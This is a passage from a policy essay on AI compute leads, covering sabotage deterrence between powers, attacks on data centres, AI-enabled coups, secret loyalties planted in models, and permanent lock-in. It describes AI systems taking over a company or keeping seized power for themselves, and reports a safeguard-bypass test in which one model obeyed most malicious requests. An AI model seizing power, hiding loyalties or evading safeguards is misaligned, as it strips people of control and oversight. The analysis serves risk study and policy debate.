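Followers can also act before the lead matures, for example by joining forces, but this would do little to close the gap in chips. If the United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a coalition of China and every other country would have only a third as many as the United States. Many of those other countries are American allies and would be unlikely to join.

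A coalition would be more useful for withholding what the leader can't make itself, such as ASML's machines, and for sharing nuclear protection. To dominate a coalition of several nuclear powers, the leader would have to disarm all of them at once, because any member that kept its weapons could retaliate, and attacking them one at a time would warn the rest. Even a weak member with a few well-hidden weapons would make the leader's task much harder.

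### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence out of fear. The follower may lose its independence if the leader builds superintelligence and controls it, and everyone may be in danger if the leader loses control. Either way, the follower has reason to stop the project, first by secretly corrupting training runs, then by openly hacking data centres and, as a last resort, by bombing them. Since the leader can foresee this, it might not make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

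A simple calculation shows when such a threat is believable. Let p be the chance that the leader will dominate the follower if nobody stops it, and s the chance that sabotage prevents this. Let L be how bad domination would be for the follower, and W how bad the consequences of the sabotage would be, including any war. The follower gains from sabotage if:

p × s × L > W

Suppose the follower considers bombing the leader's data centres, which would cause a war half as bad as domination by the leader. If bombing has a 60% chance of working, the follower should do it only if it is more than 83% sure that the leader would otherwise dominate. If bombing has a 40% chance of working, it isn't worthwhile even if the follower is certain. Secret sabotage is easier to justify. If the expected harm from retaliation is 5% as bad as domination, a 20% chance of success is enough once the follower is more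 than 25% sure that the leader would otherwise dominate.

Estimating p would be difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. A government might know how many chips a rival has without knowing what the rival's newest model can do. Even perfect information about the model wouldn't show what power it would give the rival. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a race between the United States and China, wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether human-level AI had brought a durable first-mover advantage.

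Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that there is no obvious red line for attacking. If AI improves in many small steps, no single step justifies a war, and a follower that waits for a clear signal may wait too long. A leader that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also use it to block an attack. Mazarr worries that each side would examine the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and might strike by mistake. Cold War deterrence was most stable when neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to attack first.

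These objections are much stronger against bombing than against secret sabotage, which a country can do on a small scale and deny. But secret sabotage may only delay the leader, and AI could make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security and surveillance made hacking and other sabotage infeasible, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. It also notes that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race because both sides slow down.

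China may not want to sabotage American AI. In the collection that includes Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might prefer to let the United States go first, copy the results and then use them more effectively. Much of China's progress may depend on American models, so sabotage could slow China down as well. China would have less to lose from sabotage if American developers stopped selling access to their best models.

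### Data centres as targets

Large data centres are tempting targets because they are immobile and depend on outside power. An attacker could hit the chips, the power lines, the cooling or the people who run them. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

A large compute lead also gives some protection against attacks on data centres. If the leader has nine units of compute and the follower has one, the follower must destroy eight units to make them equal, while the leader needs to destroy only one to leave the follower with nothing. An exchange of attacks would therefore favour the country with more chips, unless its economy and armed forces depended so heavily on AI that losing even half of its compute would be a disaster.

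The follower might have more success attacking a single project. If a developer trained its most advanced model at one or two sites, an attack on those sites could delay it by months. But the developer could rent chips from other companies and resume training from its last saved copy of the model. Once training was complete, it could store copies of the weights in many places. An attack would then reduce the number of copies the leader could run, but it would not destroy the model. So the best time to attack is before training is complete, when the follower knows least about what the model will be able to do.

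The leader can make its data centres harder to attack by hiding them, spreading them out, or adding air defences and backup power. All of these cost money, and spreading chips over distant sites can make training slower. Mueller also points out that protecting some targets is of little use if others remain exposed. A data centre that can withstand a missile may still lose its power supply or its engineers.

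Some RAND researchers would rather make both sides less vulnerable than threaten attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons. Mazarr would add a promise by each side not to attack the other's AI. These measures should make war less likely. But if nobody could disable the leader's data centres, followers would lose a way to stop a real bid for domination. They would have to rely on their own AI, their allies and their nuclear weapons.

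### Victory, loss of control or war

In the most pessimistic model, a race to superintelligence can end in only three ways. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage, or a follower sees that it is losing and starts a major war. Countries outside the race can do little except ally with one of the superpowers and hope that their ally wins without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI and treats them well.

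This result depends on the assumption that the best AI also improves the fastest, so the gap can only grow. The model also assumes that AI matters more than everything else combined, and that countries don't agree on any limits. In the model, war breaks out only if the follower can also see clearly enough that it is running out of time.

The first assumption fails if AI stops improving before it can automate most research, or if the follower can keep stealing the leader's models. The second is doubtful because a country with far worse AI may still have submarines that nobody can find. If it keeps them, the leader can win the AI race without gaining military dominance over that country. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, so that no country leads in everything. That would give followers more time and less reason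 to panic, though many small steps could still add up quickly if AI did most of the research.

Countries might also reach an agreement. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty would last during a close race, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs. China would have good reason to accept if its only alternatives were defeat or a desperate attack, but it would also have good reason to doubt the guarantee, because a United States with a decisive strategic advantage could break it at any time. The guarantee would be easier to believe if China kept a nuclear force that the United States couldn't destroy, but then the United States wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

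## Who would hold the advantage, and what concentrated chips then put at risk

Whether the United States kept a promise not to abuse a decisive advantage would depend on who controlled the country's AI at the time. That could be a coalition of countries, the US government alone, a company, or a few people who had taken over any of these.

A coalition of the United States and its allies would start with the most resources. They already produce more than half of world output and have most of the world's AI chips. Each member can also restrain the others by withholding what it supplies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. But if almost all the chips were in the United States, the other members would have little influence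 once that country no longer needed their machines and factories.

A state acting alone can move faster, and it has an army. Christiano doubts that a company could dominate as a major power might. Kokotajlo replies in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. Usually he also imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company.

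The East India Company came to rule large parts of India, but it operated under a charter from the British state, which took over its territories in 1858. A company can become very powerful abroad, but its own government can still take that power away unless the company controls the government too.

### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson considers a more direct route in an appendix to Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest. A company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips before anyone caught up. Investors would favour the company with the best demonstrations, and its better methods would let it earn more from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors.

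The company would then have nearly all the world's best AI labour but very few factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could buy only a small part of it. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of these machines and had nine months before a competitor caught up, it would end up with $512 trillion if they doubled every month, more than everyone else combined, but only $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year.

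Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level. According to a later note in the essay, much faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first. Davidson still considers the whole scenario unlikely, though "strikingly plausible".

No company is close to the starting point, since even Google has only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The government would have nine months to notice that a private company was building more industry than most countries have. Davidson expects the company to respond by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making the government dependent on its services. So even in this scenario, the company probably needs influence over its own government more than fast-growing factories.

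### Seizing power at home

People who want to rule their own country only need to overpower or outwit those at home who might resist, such as the courts, the legislature, other companies and the rest of the armed forces. They don't need a lead over any foreign rival. American and Chinese AI could be equally good while a few people in each country had sole control of its best model.

Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and engineers to keep the electricity on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection against coups by doing these people's jobs. A president or chief executive could make an AI workforce loyal to one person instead of to the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. A small group could also keep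 the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 90% chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do is only 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. But copies of a single AI model are even less independent. They will probably all obey an illegal order, or all refuse it if the developer has trained the model well to do so. A country's protection against a coup would then depend on the few people who train the model and whoever can check their work, rather than on the consciences of thousands of soldiers.

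Anthropic fears that AI will free China's government from its dependence on human enforcers. The same technology would do this for an American president or chief executive.

The plotters might also lose control of their own AI. A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that they would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily have people supervise it while it did so. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself.

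### What a compute lead adds to a coup

Replacing people takes a lot of chips. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, estimates that eight Nvidia A100s, which cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, have at least roughly the computing power of a human brain. If a dictator ran one AI monitor of that size day and night for each person under surveillance, each monitor would cost about $88,000 a year at that price. Watching a million officials, officers and engineers would cost $88 billion, about a tenth of the American defence budget. Watching all 340 million Americans would cost about $30 trillion, roughly the country's annual output.

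Such costs should fall. The price of computing has dropped somewhere between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and monitoring most people doesn't require a full-time AI with the computing power of a human brain. For now, though, only someone with a large part of a country's chips could attempt anything like this. The risk depends on the plotters' share of the chips at home rather than the country's lead over its rivals. If many independent owners hold the chips, the plotters have to seize or rent them, and their opponents can use AI too.

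The lead over other countries matters more after the coup, because foreign rivals have often helped to end dictatorships. Hitler banned all other political parties less than six months after becoming chancellor, and nobody in Germany managed to remove him. His "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A dictatorship far ahead in AI might face neither threat, since no foreign army could defeat it and no foreign society would be richer.

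An unchecked ruler might also find it easier to preserve the lead by banning sales that spread the country's technology. As Forethought notes, many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade, but a small group that had seized power could ignore those objections and use obedient AI systems to enforce the ban. The lead might therefore last under a dictatorship even if it would fade under a democratic government.

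### How a temporary advantage could become permanent

Dictators die, their successors change course, and new technologies upset the balance of power. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could remove these sources of change. It calls a feature of the world "locked in" when its long-run future used to be really uncertain and is now much less so.

Suppose a government with no serious rivals wants to preserve a constitution, or a dictator's wishes, forever. It could train an AI to understand them in detail, store copies of it around the world, and let other AI systems do the work of the army, police and civil service. Those systems' goals might slowly change as they learned new things, so the government could reset them regularly and consult a fresh copy of the original AI about difficult cases. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original AI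 to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Having several copies vote would prevent many mistakes. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But if all the copies have the same flaw, voting doesn't help.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such a government could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this is likely. It would also require a way to give AI the intended goals, but the method would only have to work for AI of about human ability, and could be slow and expensive because the government would have no competitors.

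The government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. A regime with a 10% risk of falling in each decade has a 35% chance of lasting a century. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, with the same 10% risk per period, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

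### Why lock-in might fail

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that an AI that need not die won't necessarily keep the same goals or take over the world. Nations, cities and companies can already outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it becomes outdated and stops working well. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument relies on a single AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else, and he considers that unlikely.

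Resetting AI systems partly answers this objection, because nobody can reset a city or a company to its original state. But a regime that keeps resetting its AI systems, or forbids them to think about dangerous ideas, will learn more slowly than one that doesn't. It can do this safely only if it has no rivals. A dictator who controlled one country while others kept up in AI would have to adapt to survive, and adapting might change the regime.

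Ending ageing may also prolong a dictator's rule less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators lose power in other ways, such as coups, so a dictator who didn't age would still need loyal AI to guard against those.

Some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the argument's weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

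These doubts are strongest for claims about lock-in lasting millions of years. A regime that nobody could remove for a century would be bad enough, and its technology wouldn't have to be nearly as perfect. It would still need protection from foreign enemies, though, and a country that can't disarm its nuclear rivals can't impose its rule on them. Lock-in within one country therefore seems easier than worldwide lock-in.

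### The case for keeping chips in few hands

Anthropic wants democracies to have a large lead partly because, in a close race, fear of falling behind may discourage governments from regulating AI and lead developers to skip safety checks. In the company's preferred scenario for 2028, the few leading developers are all American, and democracies use their lead of a year or two over China to set rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were clearly behind.

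The company has some evidence that spreading the technology to more developers would make it less safe. Only 3 of China's 13 top AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Adding developers also raises the risk even if all are equally careful. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 6% with three developers and 33% with 20.

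But a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. If three of them are equally good and a year ahead of China, each still risks losing customers when it delays a release for testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* (2026). A larger lead makes it easier to do both, but companies will use the extra time for safety only if they agree to or the government makes them.

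### The case against a few unchecked holders

MacAskill has suggested that humanity might need institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries while people work out what kind of future they want. Hanson replies that he worries more about such institutions than about the competition, because any central power able to limit it could also impose its own values permanently. The same objection applies to a government or company that controls most of the world's chips for the sake of safety.

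MacAskill shares some of this fear. Forethought's essay argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Even a well-meaning dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments, so moral mistakes could go uncorrected. These problems would apply equally to a dictatorship that arose from a safety policy.

Rivals with their own chips can prevent this. If one company plans a coup, other companies and public bodies with equally good AI might detect the plan and help to stop it. But if one company accidentally releases an AI that helps terrorists make a virus, having more companies with the same AI could make things worse. Spreading chips among more owners therefore helps most against abuse of power, but the best protection against accidents and misuse by outsiders is to have fewer owners.

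Governments can partly avoid this choice by separating the ownership of chips from control over their use. A few companies could run all the largest data centres while several independent bodies had the right to inspect the models, use them and block dangerous projects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such measures, including audits for secret loyalties and access to the most capable AI for more than one part of government. MacAskill's coalition would do something similar between countries. These arrangements are slower than a single decision-maker, and they can fail if one member has physical control of the chips and stops obeying the others.

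### When even a short lead is dangerous

Whether concentrating chips is wise depends on how long the lead lasts and whether independent people can find out what its holder is doing and stop it in time.

| | Checked holder | Unchecked holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Durable lead** | There are years for safety work and for agreeing on rules. The main danger is that the checks weaken while the lead lasts. | The holder could dominate other countries or its own citizens for as long as it likes. Concentrating chips would have created this danger. |
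| **Fleeting lead** | There are some months to prepare defences before others have the same AI. Concentration gains little, but costs little if the lead does fade. | Others restore the balance if the holder does nothing drastic. If it does something irreversible first, the lead's later disappearance doesn't help. |

Anthropic's argument is about the top left cell and relies on a democratic government and its laws to provide the checks. Critics of concentration fear the top right. A policy meant to produce one could produce the other, because the same chips, secrecy and export controls make the lead last in both. An election or a coup could move a country from left to right without changing its lead.

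Even a lead that is sure to disappear, as in the bottom right cell, is dangerous if its holder can do something irreversible before it ends. At today's pace, a missile shield or large-scale industry in space would take years to build, far longer than the six to nine months by which American developers lead China. But Hitler destroyed Germany's other political parties within that span, without AI. A developer could also build a secret loyalty into a model within months, and that loyalty could remain in army computers long after other companies had caught up.

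At today's pace, a short lead threatens the leading country's own citizens more than foreign powers. If AI made research and construction much faster, the leading country could do more against others in the same few months. Checks also take time to set up. If a legislature starts on a law requiring audits only when a company is six months ahead, and needs a year to pass it, the law comes six months after the company could have acted.
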